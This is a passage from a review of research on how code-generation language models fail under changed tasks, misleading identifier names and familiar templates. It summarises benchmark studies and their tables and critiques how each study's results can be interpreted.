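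Each neighbourhood had 100 versions. The researchers gave every version to 22 models five times at each of two temperature settings, which produced 1.32 million answers. They wrote the questions from scratch to keep them out of training data. To grade an answer, they ran fixed tests and then compared the program with a reference solution on random inputs. Two experienced programmers also solved one version of each question. After the checks, the researchers clarified the wording of ten questions and corrected the grading of ten.

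The researchers sorted the neighbourhoods by how consistently each model solved them. The table gives the number out of 60 for six models at their default temperature:

| Model | Every answer correct | Every version solved at least once | Some versions never solved | No correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 11 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 17 | 15 | 28 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 26 | 19 | 2 |
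| Llama-3.1-405B | 12 | 19 | 27 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7 | 28 | 22 | 3 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 0 | 6 | 52 | 2 |

No model answered everything correctly at either temperature. Errors in the frame, such as missing functions, wrong names and wrong numbers of arguments, together affected 0.38% of answers on average. Far more often, the program ran but returned the wrong result. These are all older models, and the results don't describe current ones.

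Honarvar and colleagues focus mainly on what they call inconsistent generalisation, where a model solves some versions in a neighbourhood and fails others all five times. In their example, Llama-3.1-405B had to write a program to count the submatrices (rectangular blocks within a grid) that contain a given number of integers. It was right all five times when the number was 107 and wrong all five times when it was 111. One of the failing programs counted only the non-zero entries in each block.

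The label is weaker evidence than it seems, because chance can produce it. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving every version, whatever the number. It will fail a given version five times in a row with probability 1/32. Across 100 versions, the chance that this happens at least once is

1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 96%.

The neighbourhood would almost certainly be labelled inconsistent generalisation even though the numbers made no difference. If the model solved each version 80% of the time, the chance of that label would be only 3%, so the label is more informative when a model is usually right. At temperature 0, the five runs are nearly identical, so they add little evidence about whether a failure will persist.

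The study also assumes that all versions of a question are about equally hard, which is clearly untrue of some. One question requires counting a set's subsets of a given size. GPT-4o's program for size 90 listed every subset in memory before counting them, which works only for small sets. Other failures involved very narrow or empty ranges. Asked to return the positive integers in a list from position 0 to position 1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the values at those positions as the ends of a numerical range. For the list `[4, 6, 8]`, its program returned `[4, 5, 6]` instead of `[4, 6]`.

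Mistakes like this fit the idea that models rely on familiar patterns, since a programmer would rarely ask for such a range. But Turbulence has no original solution from training data to compare with the failing code. It can show where a model stops generalising, and repeating the suspicious versions many more times could show whether the numbers affect the result.

### Small changes that leave the answer the same

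HMI and Turbulence both change the correct answer. Djiré and colleagues instead kept it the same and made the input progressively less familiar. They were studying memorisation advantage, the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on similar unseen data.

For tasks with a written description, a paraphrasing model produced five versions, which the researchers ordered by distance from the original wording. For tasks that began with code, they replaced more and more variable names with random ones. They collected three answers at each level. The sensitivity score keeps only the largest drop between levels, so small random differences can raise it.

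Sensitivity varied widely by task and benchmark:

| Task or benchmark | Typical sensitivity |
|---|---|
| StarCoder on APPS, a set of programming problems | about 0.8 |
| Program repair other than Defects4J | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Test generation | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Defects4J | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Code summarisation | below 0.3 |
| CVEFixes | below 0.1 |

StarCoder's score on APPS is the best evidence for the method, since the model's training data included APPS, according to the paper. But the training data also included CodeContests, where StarCoder's score did not stand out in the same way. The method therefore detected at most one of two benchmarks known to be in the training data.

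The weakest inference is that a model generalises because it has low sensitivity to changes in the prompt. Chen, Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B helps to check this, because they also tested the model on misspelled prompts, such as one beginning "wrITE a fUnCTIon T0 fnid teh area". Before training, the misspellings reduced the model's accuracy by 23%. After 20 epochs of training on the original tasks and solutions, they reduced it by only 10%. Ordinary rewording did not reduce accuracy before training and reduced it by about 1% afterwards.

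Training on the exact tasks had made the model less sensitive to noise, the opposite of what the memorisation-advantage test assumes. A model that knows a task well can evidently recognise it through spelling mistakes. Djiré and colleagues similarly suggest that, for Defects4J and CVEFixes, many copies of an example in the training data might teach a model to tolerate small changes around it. The low scores for those two benchmarks therefore don't show that they are free of memorisation.

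Recalling an old solution helps a model when the prompt is only reworded, but hurts it when the requirements change and the old answer is wrong. Testing both kinds of change on the same tasks would be more informative than testing either alone, because a model that handles rewording but keeps returning the old program after the requirements change would be showing much stronger signs of harmful memorisation.

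### Counting reuse of the old algorithm

In *AlgoBench*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) check directly whether models give the old solution. They changed 300 difficult problems from LeetCode and three contest sites so that each needed a different or faster algorithm. For example, a program can quickly sum stretches of a fixed list by storing running totals. If the numbers keep changing, those totals go out of date, and the program needs a more elaborate data structure.

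A new problem was accepted only if the original solution failed it, a new solution agreed with a slow but reliable one on small inputs, the wording was different enough, and the new solution was fast enough. Of 1,212 candidates, 598 passed. Without the check that the original solution failed, that solution still worked on 38.7% of the problems, compared with 3.2% in the finished set.

They then calculated a trap rate, the share of a model's wrong answers that reused the source algorithm. The main comparison includes two more recent models:

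| Model | Source problems solved | Changed problems solved | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 50.0% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.3% | 55.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.5% | 56.5% | 12.8% |

Both newer models lost at least 30 points of accuracy on the changed tasks, but most of their wrong answers did not reuse the old algorithm. An index based mainly on lost accuracy could therefore overstate how often models return to the old solution.

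The exact rates are uncertain. When Song and colleagues sorted 400 of GPT-4o's failures by hand, 42.3% were old-solution traps, more than twice the rate in the main comparison. Another 21.8% used a suitable approach that was too slow. Some of the paper's comparisons use only 11 problems, and GPT-4o loses no accuracy in one of them. The tests also missed at least one trap, letting models pass a changed packing problem with a shortcut that doesn't always find the best answer.

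Song and colleagues also tried adding the most similar source problem to the prompt, and report that this can increase reuse of the old algorithm. For GPT-5.4, the trap rate among wrong answers rose from 19.2% to 27.5%. But the model also solved more problems, 70.7% instead of 55.8%, so traps fell from about 8.5% to 8.1% of all its answers. Claude Opus 4.5 shows the same pattern, with traps falling from 5.6% to 4.9% of all answers. Of the seven models tested, only Gemini 2.5 Flash (from 2.0% to 10.9%) and Llama-3.3-70B (from zero to 4.1%) reused the old algorithm more often overall.

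Even a confirmed trap doesn't prove that a model remembered the source problem. Many of the old algorithms are standard textbook methods, and a model could choose one because it seems to suit the new problem. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the changed problems to a model that had never trained on their sources and seeing whether it fell into the same traps.

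## Function and variable names that point the wrong way

A single misleading name can also lead a model to the wrong program. Most of the time names help, because in public code they usually match what the code does. They can even reveal bugs that don't cause an error. For example, if a program passes `height` and then `width` to a function that expects the width first, the code still runs because both values are numbers. *Detecting Argument-Swap Bugs Using Context-Enhanced Code Representations* (2026) describes a detector that uses names to find such mistakes.

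A name becomes a shortcut when a model follows it even though the code or the task description contradicts it. Function names are especially likely to become shortcuts because they usually describe the task. The class name `Solution` doesn't describe the task, and a file path such as `hw3/starter.py` only suggests what kind of file it is.

This invented function has a misleading name:

```python
def largest_gap(nums):
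    return min(b - a for a, b in zip(nums, nums[1:]))
```

In the list `[1, 4, 6]`, the neighbouring numbers differ by 3 and 2, so the function returns 2. A model that relied on the name would predict 3. This is a test of understanding given code, and the body settles the answer. The same name can also test writing new code:

```python
def largest_gap(nums):
    """Return the smallest difference between neighbouring numbers."""
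```

The model should follow the description and use `min`, though this is slightly less certain here because the programmer's mistake could be in the description rather than the name. Most research on misleading names is about understanding code, and its results don't automatically apply to writing code.

### Understanding code with the wrong names

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, give an unusually clear example. They asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a 50-line animation script that contained this function:

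```javascript
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` returns a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. So `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`. The names `upper` and `lower` also triggered the error, while `multiplier` and `offset` did not.

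Only the names changed, so the names caused most of the errors. But Karvonen and colleagues were searching for unexpected behaviour, so this example can't show how often names mislead models. They also ran the model without extended reasoning.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied the effect more systematically and called it "lexical superstition", meaning that a model gives too much weight to the words in names. They tested four general-purpose or coding models, all fairly old by now, and several smaller ones. They renamed functions, parameters and variables in three ways without changing what the code did:

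- similar names, which keep roughly the same meaning;
- uninformative placeholders, such as `func0` and `var0`;
- misleading names, taken from an unrelated program.

In the most revealing test, a model saw a program with misleading names and had to choose between two descriptions. One was correct, and the other described the program the names came from. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
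|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the models did almost as well with placeholders as with the original names, so they could identify the right description from the code alone. Their losses with misleading names must therefore come mainly from relying on those names, not from lacking the original ones.

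The effect was much smaller when the answer was visible in the surrounding code. Shen and colleagues asked three models to identify the type, such as text or a list, of each of 317 variables whose types could be determined from nearby lines. Renaming variables changed accuracy by at most 3.2 points, and no change from the original score was statistically significant.

They also tried to correct the problem in code summarisation by changing the prompt. In one prompt, they warned the model that the names might be altered and told it to replace them with placeholders before answering. This and other prompts recovered some of the lost quality, but none recovered all of it.

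### Which names matter most

Shen and colleagues also replaced one name at a time and scored the models' summaries by their overlap with reference summaries. The average score was 16.8 after replacing a function name, 18.5 after replacing a parameter and 19.0 after replacing a local variable. How often each name appears can't explain this order, because a function's name appeared only 1.1 times per program on average and a parameter appeared 3.3 times.

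The paper treats the result as an association. Function names also differ from the other names in position and in how much they describe, and the experiment did not separate these factors. The scoring method may have contributed too, since a good summary often uses some of the same words as the function's name.

An older study, *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), found a similar order in one task but not in another. It retrained GraphCodeBERT, an early code model, on programs with random or shuffled names. When the model searched for the Python function that matched a description, its ranking score fell from 68.2% to 55.4% with random function names and to 59.8% with random variable names. When it judged whether two Java programs did the same thing, changing any one kind of name lowered its score by less than 2.5 points, and variable names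 mattered slightly more than function names. A function's name is probably most important when the task is to match code with a description.

### Predicting what a program returns

A model that has to work out a program's exact output can follow the code line by line and ignore the names. Wrong names should therefore matter less, and Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this in *When Names Disappear*. They gave four models 96 of the more complex programs from LiveCodeBench. In one version, the names suggested the wrong operation, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers. In another, the names were strings of near-identical characters.

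| Model | Original names | Misleading names | Look-alike names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 82.3% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 93.8% | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 97.2% | 91.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 75.5% | 56.4% |

Misleading names lowered scores by at most 5.5 points, much less than look-alike names did. A misleading name still helps a model keep track of which variable is which, whereas look-alike names make that harder. The pattern was less consistent on 37 larger programs organised into classes, where misleading names hurt Qwen3-Coder more than any other renaming did.

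Correct names can also lead to wrong answers. Le and colleagues gave the same programs new inputs and counted how often a model returned the output for the old input. GPT-4o did this on 13 LiveCodeBench programs with the original names, five with look-alike names and two with misleading names. Llama 4 Maverick did it on nine, five and three, and DeepSeek V3 on none. Familiar names apparently led two of the models to reproduce an old answer instead of working out the new one.

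### Does reasoning before answering help?

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in 17 models. Its 1,279 questions also test understanding, mostly by asking for a program's output. It replaced names only with neutral placeholders and put the misleading information in comments, print statements and hints about the answer. It is therefore good evidence about misleading words in code, but only indirect evidence about misleading names.

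The results for each type of change come from an earlier version of *CodeCrash*, whose overall averages are almost the same. When models answered directly, neutral names lowered accuracy by an average of 8.2 points on programs from LeetCode users. The drop was only 2.4 points on a set of synthetic programs whose functions were already called `f`. The next table gives the average share of their original accuracy that the models lost:

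| Change to the program | Direct answer | Step-by-step answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral names, convoluted conditions and useless code together | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Misleading comments | 24.1% | 14.9% |
| Misleading print statements | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| Plausible but wrong hints | 19.7% | 6.2% |

Step-by-step reasoning reduced every loss without eliminating any. It helped least with print statements, which models often incorporated into their reasoning. The comparison doesn't separate neutral names from the other structural changes, so it can't show how much reasoning helps with names alone.

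Reasoning also made instructions more effective. When DeepSeek-V3 answered directly, telling it to ignore comments raised its accuracy on the LeetCode programs with misleading comments only slightly, from 39.7% to 41.8%. When it reasoned step by step, the same instruction raised its accuracy from 70.2% to 82.1%, still below its 92.1% on the unmodified programs.

Lam and colleagues also tested three models trained to reason at length before answering, one of them at two levels of effort. The table gives the change in accuracy on the LeetCode programs, in points:

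| Model | All structural changes | Misleading comments | Wrong hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | −0.6 | −12.3 | −19.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | −0.2 | −5.6 | −28.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.3 | −2.7 | −0.6 |
| QwQ-32B | −0.2 | −4.6 | −1.0 |

The structural changes included replacing the original names with neutral ones, so losing the original names hardly affected these models. More reasoning effort halved the accuracy o3-mini lost to misleading comments but made it more vulnerable to wrong hints. QwQ-32B was usually right despite the hints, but the average length of its reasoning more than doubled. On four of the 479 questions, it wrote over 32,000 tokens. In one, it found the correct output early, kept rechecking it against the hint, and ended by repeating "Hmm" more than 12,000 times.

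When models try to understand code, reasoning usually reduces the effect of misleading text, but it can introduce new errors when a wrong hint seems credible. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest reasoning models may handle misleading text better.

### Writing code under a misleading name

Early research on names in code generation focused on robustness, testing whether a small change to a name would degrade the output. Yang, Zhou and colleagues took this approach in *How Important Are Good Method Names in Neural Code Generation?* (2024). *ReCode* (2022) misspelled HumanEval's function names and changed their style. It counted a task as solved only if the model succeeded with every altered version of the name.

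A 16-billion-parameter CodeGen model trained further on Python solved 30.5% of tasks with the original names, 27.4% when the names had typing errors, 29.9% when they had swapped letters and 29.3% when they were in camel case (`likeThis`). Some smaller models lost about a quarter of their original score to typing errors. A misspelled name still describes the right task, so these results show sensitivity to unusual text rather than a tendency to follow a name with the wrong meaning.

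Shen and colleagues tested misleading names directly. They gave models the signature and first few lines of a HumanEval solution, left out the task description, and asked for the rest. The scores are pass@1:

| Model | Original names | Similar names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.9% | 61.4% | 65.4% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2% | 52.3% | 58.3% | 40.9% |
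| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2% | 83.1% | 89.4% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 73.2% |

Here, too, misleading names did more damage than placeholders. They lowered scores by 11 to 29 points, while placeholders lowered them by less than 5 and improved DeepSeek-Coder-V2's score.

One original function calculates the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the numbers from their mean. After the renaming, GPT-3.5-turbo had to continue from these lines:

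```python
def even_odd_count(num: list[float]) -> float:
    even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
```

The second line calculates a mean, which doesn't help count even numbers. The model still wrote code to count the even and odd numbers and return the difference. For `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, its program returns 0, but the correct answer is 1. When placeholders replaced the misleading names, the same model completed the function correctly.

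This test combines both abilities, because the model has to work out the task from the code above before it can write the rest. It probably also exaggerates how much misleading names affect ordinary prompts, because without a description, names are among the few clues to what the function should do. A programmer could go wrong in the same way.

Ismailov and Asanova's experiment with one-word changes to LeetCode problems is a better guide to prompts with full descriptions. Models passed the old problem's tests less often when the function had a neutral name, so the descriptive name had evidently led some of them to solve the old problem. Reasoning at length didn't help, which suggests that it may help less with writing code than with predicting its output. But the experiment changed the task as well as the name, and it didn't isolate the effect of reasoning on misleading names.

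### Swapping two built-in functions

An older and more extreme test changes the meaning of names that almost every Python programmer knows. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023), a prompt begins by swapping two of Python's built-in functions, such as `len`, which measures length, and `print`:

```python
len, print = print, len
def print_len(x):
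    "Print the length of x"
```

After the first line, `print` measures length and `len` prints, so the correct body is `len(print(x))`. The familiar `print(len(x))` is now wrong.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues made 1,000 such tasks from functions in public repositories. They calculated the probability each completion model gave to the original body and to a version with the two names swapped, rather than asking the model to write the body. Every completion model gave the original, wrong body the higher probability on every task, so accuracy was zero.

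The effect of model size varied by family. In OPT, GPT-3 and InstructGPT, the preference for the wrong body grew stronger with size. CodeGen and FLAN-T5 showed no clear trend, and Codex improved, although the comparison covered only two sizes.

Chat models were instead shown both versions and asked to choose the correct one, which tests understanding more than writing. Anthropic's Claude models chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less than 4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

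These results show that in 2023, familiar code could strongly override an explicit instruction. The models may have preferred the wrong body partly from recall, because it was the function's real text from a public repository. Programmers also almost never swap `len` and `print`, so the zero score is weak evidence of how often these models failed in normal use.

Two later studies address the wider question, but neither repeated the Python test, so they don't show how a current model would handle swapped Python functions. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that giving reasoning models more time to reason caused little decline in performance on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Code over Words*, by Xu, Yin and colleagues, found that larger models can still do worse than smaller ones when a game's rules contradict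 familiar associations, for example by making lava safe.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and wrong names in reconstructed code

A model can also understand a program correctly and still write the wrong names. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, studied this in Claude Opus 4.6 using obfuscated JavaScript, which is code deliberately made hard to read. Such code often stores its names in an encoded table. Guzmán Lorenzo put wrong names into the code before obfuscating it, then asked the model to make it readable again.

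The main program arranges the points of a graph by making them push each other apart. The wrong names included `attraction` for the repulsive force and `amplification` for damping, which slows the points down. The result depended heavily on the request:

| Request | Runs with `attraction` in the code | Runs with `amplification` in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Deobfuscate the program | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
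| Rewrite it with correct names | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Write a fresh implementation | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Three different prompts told the model to verify the names. It took longer on these prompts, but both wrong names still appeared in all nine runs. The paper's figure of 12 out of 12 includes three runs with no such instruction.

In 15 of the 17 runs where the model kept a wrong name, it still described the operation correctly in a comment or in the accompanying text. When the code was readable from the start, the model corrected misleading names in every test, though each test was a single exploratory run.

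The model may have treated deobfuscation as recovering the original text, in which case it would be reasonable to keep whatever names were in the table. This fits the large improvement when the prompt asked for a fresh implementation. It is a weaker defence when the prompt explicitly asked for names that matched the calculations.

The model kept the implausible name `combustion` for repulsion as reliably as it kept `attraction`. But when engineering terms replaced all the relevant names, it corrected them in all five runs. Guzmán Lorenzo suggests that a consistent set of names from another field may be easier to recognise as wrong.

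The main pattern also appeared in a second program, which finds the shortest path. The model kept wrong names in all five deobfuscation runs, but in none of the runs where it wrote a fresh implementation. The evidence is limited to two programs, with three to six runs per condition. The person who designed the tests also judged the comments, knowing which names were wrong.

A wrong but consistent name doesn't change what a program does, so this failure would not lower pass@1. But it can mislead whoever reads the code next, including another model. In a small follow-up, new instances of Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the reconstructed code. Each model flagged the wrong names in two of three runs, but neither removed them all in any run.

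## Tasks that six different models all fail

Models from many developers write placeholders, so other template-driven failures may also be common to many models. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks that every model fails. They gave 865 Python tasks to six models from different developers: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-Coder, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-3.2-24B. Each model had one attempt per task, and all six failed 114 of the tasks.

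| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved by all six | Failed by all six | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 113 | 1 | under 1 |
| MBPP | 378 | 318 | 2 | under 1 |
| LiveCodeBench, January to April 2025 | 175 | 43 | 35 | 2 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 148 | 14 | 76 | 21 |

The last column comes from multiplying the six models' failure rates. It is high for BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of BigCodeBench's most difficult tasks, because each model failed 68% to 77% of them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general rule for two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their errors:

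shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two models that each fail 70% of tasks will both fail 49% of them if their failures are uncorrelated, and 59.5% if the correlation is 0.5. Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee a low correlation. When Gorbett and colleagues had open models judge true-or-false claims, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation only from 0.36 to 0.26.

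The six code models shared far more failures than independence predicts. But any mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce such an excess, so the counts alone are not evidence of a shared template. Sharifloo and colleagues therefore read the failing programs and sorted them into four patterns:

| Failure pattern | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench-Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
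| Flawed or incomplete algorithm | 0 | 1 | 31 | 35 | 67 |
| Wrong problem mapping | 1 | 0 | 20 | 24 | 45 |
| Formatting mistakes | 0 | 0 | 10 | 32 | 42 |
| Mishandled edge cases | 0 | 1 | 1 | 27 | 29 |

Wrong problem mapping means treating a task as a different kind of problem, often a more familiar one. The totals add up to more than 114 because a task can have several labels. Different models sometimes failed the same task in different ways, so there may be fewer than 45 tasks on which all six made this mapping mistake.

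### The bracket task

HumanEval task 132, the only one that all six models failed, is to write a function that takes a string of square brackets and returns whether it contains a valid subsequence with at least one nested pair. A subsequence keeps characters in order but can skip some, so the function must check whether the characters `[[]]` appear in that order.

According to Sharifloo and colleagues, all six models treated this as the standard problem of checking for balanced brackets. The models used a stack, adding each opening bracket to a list and removing one at each closing bracket, and returned `True` at the first sign of nesting. The first program below is invented to match that description, and the second is correct:

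```python
# Stack method
def is_nested(string):
    stack = []
    for c in string:
        if c == "[":
            stack.append(c)
        elif stack:
            stack.pop()
            if stack:
                return True
    return False

# Look for [[]] in order, skipping other characters
def is_nested(string):
    rest = iter(string)
    return all(c in rest for c in "[[]]")
```

| String | Stack method | Correct answer |
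|---|---|---|
| `[[]]` | True | True |
| `[][]` | False | False |
| `[[]` | True | False |
| `[][]]` | False | True |

In `[[]`, one opening bracket never closes. In `[][]]`, the first, third, fourth and fifth characters form `[[]]`, but the stack never holds more than one bracket.

A program like this uses the stack familiar from balanced-bracket problems, but it doesn't test for balance, since it returns `False` for the balanced string `[][]`. The models may have adapted the stack to look for nesting and overlooked the word "subsequence". Replacing the brackets with letters and asking whether a string contains `a`, `a`, `b` and `b` in that order would help test this. If the models solved that version, the brackets themselves would probably be what led them to use a stack.

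### A convention that divided the models

Models sometimes differ in whether they follow a common programming convention. Task 147 in BigCodeBench-Hard involves iterating over a range of IP addresses. By convention, the first address in a block identifies the network and the last is used to broadcast to every device on it, so programmers usually skip both. Claude Sonnet 4 skipped them and failed the tests, while Llama-3.3-70B included every address, as the prompt literally requested, and passed.

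Llama had the fewest failures on BigCodeBench-Hard, 101 to Claude's 109, although it had the most on HumanEval and MBPP. With one attempt per task, chance could explain a gap of eight. However, Sharifloo and colleagues found that Llama's advantage often came from reading prompts literally, while stronger models added reasonable assumptions that the tests rejected. Both models had presumably seen plenty of networking code, but only one followed its convention here.

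### Why complexity mattered only on LiveCodeBench

To test whether the models share failures because the tasks are hard, Sharifloo and colleagues measured how complicated each reference solution was, using its length, branching, nesting, function calls, data structures and recursion. On LiveCodeBench, several of these measures were higher for tasks that more models failed, and one explained as much as 32% of the variation in failures. On the other three benchmarks, none had a statistically significant effect.

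Differences between the benchmarks probably explain this. LiveCodeBench's problems vary in difficulty, and harder ones often need longer programs with more branches. HumanEval and MBPP solutions are less than a quarter as long on average, and all six models solved most of the tasks, so there is little variation to explain. BigCodeBench-Hard has plenty of failures, but many depend on details such as the expected format of a file, which can make a short program fail as easily as a long one.

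The result for BigCodeBench-Hard is less certain than the others. Length and nesting each explained about 14% or 15% of the variation, with p-values of 0.07 to 0.09. Across 148 tasks, a relationship that strong would be highly significant, so either the analysis used far fewer data points or one of the figures is wrong. But a separate rank correlation was also weak.

### Ambiguous prompts and faulty tests

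Models can all fail a task because the task is flawed, even if they share no weakness. Sharifloo and colleagues found that many BigCodeBench-Hard prompts leave out details that the tests require. For example, models sometimes chose CSV column names that the tests did not expect. A model passes such a task only if it guesses the missing details correctly. Sharifloo and colleagues don't report how many of the 114 tasks had this problem.

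The tasks that all six models fail also include a higher share of impossible tasks than the full benchmark does. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 tasks are impossible to pass, and that all six models fail the same 10% of the other 980. The impossible tasks make up only 2% of the benchmark, but 17% of the 118 shared failures.

*UniCode* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller effect of this kind in a benchmark of generated contest problems. Experts judged 98.2% of 113 sampled problems valid. When the researchers checked 115 problems that every model had failed, they removed nine (7.8%) for ambiguous examples or flawed tests.

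### How often models choose the wrong algorithm

*UniCode* also tests whether models fall back on old solutions. Its problems are variations on existing ones, with changed rules, larger inputs or two problems combined. Models scored an average of 31.2% lower on these than on the original problems. A language model sorted the failures by type. The main types were modelling errors, where the program uses the wrong kind of algorithm, and complexity errors, where it uses one that is too slow. Zheng and colleagues chart the share of each type but don't give the numbers.

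In "seed-problem regression", a model reuses the original problem's logic on the new task. In one example, the original task is to find the largest product of any subset of up to 12 numbers. The new task has up to 200 numbers and fixes the size of the subset. Some models still tried every combination. Twelve numbers have only 4,095 non-empty subsets, but there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways to choose 100 numbers from 200. This fits seed-problem regression, although a programmer without a better idea might also try every combination.

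Their other example is less convincing. The new task is to remove *k* numbers from a list so that the rest can form a palindrome that alternates between odd and even. GPT-4o and Gemini only counted the odd and even numbers. With `[1, 2, 3]` and *k* = 0, the counts allow an alternating order, but no order gives a palindrome. A program for the original palindrome problem would have rejected this list, so the models dropped the palindrome requirement rather than reusing the original solution.

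Human experts have classified smaller samples:

- Souza, Gheyi and colleagues (2025), in *Code Generation with Small Language Models*, reviewed 21 problems from the contest site Codeforces that the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 had failed.
- Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Idea First, Code Later*, had a contest medallist check 22 solution plans, half written by GPT-5 and half by DeepSeek-R1.

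Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM-based Competitive Program Generation*, used a language model to help classify DeepSeek-R1's errors on 80 problems from 2024 contests. The categories closest to wrong problem mapping have these rates:

| Study | What the researchers classified | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharifloo and colleagues | 114 tasks that six models failed | Wrong problem mapping | 39% |
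| Souza and colleagues | 21 problems that Phi-4 failed | Fundamentally wrong code | 24% |
| Hadhoud and colleagues | 22 plans, seven of them incorrect | Wrong algorithm | 23% |
| Wei and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1's errors | Incorrect algorithm | 12.4% |
| Wei and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1's errors | Misunderstood requirements | 10.6% |

These rates aren't directly comparable, and a wrong algorithm isn't necessarily a familiar one. Souza and colleagues report that Phi-4 sometimes tried to solve a completely different task in all three attempts, but they don't say whether that task was better known. They also traced one failure to their own software, which had dropped exponents from the problem statement.

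A larger Codeforces study, *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (Jha and Jha, 2026), tested two models on 315 problems. When the models had to write a plan first, wrong answers made up 92.0% of GPT-4o's failures and 69.6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The study can't settle the question because it sorted failures by problem type and kind of error, not by the algorithm in the program.

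Comparing broad types of algorithm wouldn't be enough either. In the study by Hadhoud and colleagues, 13 of the 22 plans used the same types of algorithm as the expert solution. One of the matching plans was wrong, and some plans that didn't match were correct.

### Comparing the wrong programs

The wrong programs themselves can help to separate the possible causes of a shared failure:

- If the models share a template, their programs should give the same wrong answers, and those answers should be right for a more familiar problem.
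- If the task is simply hard, the programs are more likely to fail in different ways or run too slowly.
- If the task is bad, the programs should fit a reasonable reading of the prompt.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, come closest to making this comparison. Five coding agents, running 23 models between them, wrote programs in Python, Rust and Pascal from one specification for a missile-launch decision. The 48 programs that passed an initial screening then ran on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of these inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Among the faulty programs, 87 of the 158 pairs from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs.

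Most of the faults were in two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method finds the smallest circle that encloses the points. Many programs instead calculated the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 2, but the circumcircle has a radius of 2.5. With a limit of 2.2, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle rejects them.

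The programs correctly perform a different, well-known calculation, which is stronger evidence of wrong problem mapping than the bracket task provides. Ron and colleagues also separated these faults from an ambiguity in the specification, which allowed two ways of measuring an angle that could give different results near a threshold.

Human programmers make shared mistakes too. The specification comes from a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 programmers implemented it separately. Their programs failed together more often than chance predicts, and many of the shared faults were in geometric calculations. A shared mistake may therefore reflect a natural misconception as well as a pattern in the training data.

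Even a record of which tests each program failed can be misleading. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs by 12 models on 224 contest problems. If one program fails six of 30 tests and another fails five, they should share 6 × 5 / 30 = 1 failure by chance. On average, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. Some of this overlap may arise because certain tests are harder.

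The researchers then read about 650 faulty programs from 15 problems. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most shared an underlying fault, which was that they relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. Comparing only their test results would have made these programs look much more varied than they were.

Weaker models wrote more similar code and shared more failures. Nogueira and colleagues suggest this may be because those models rely on generic solution patterns. By contrast, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree on wrong answers to multiple-choice questions.

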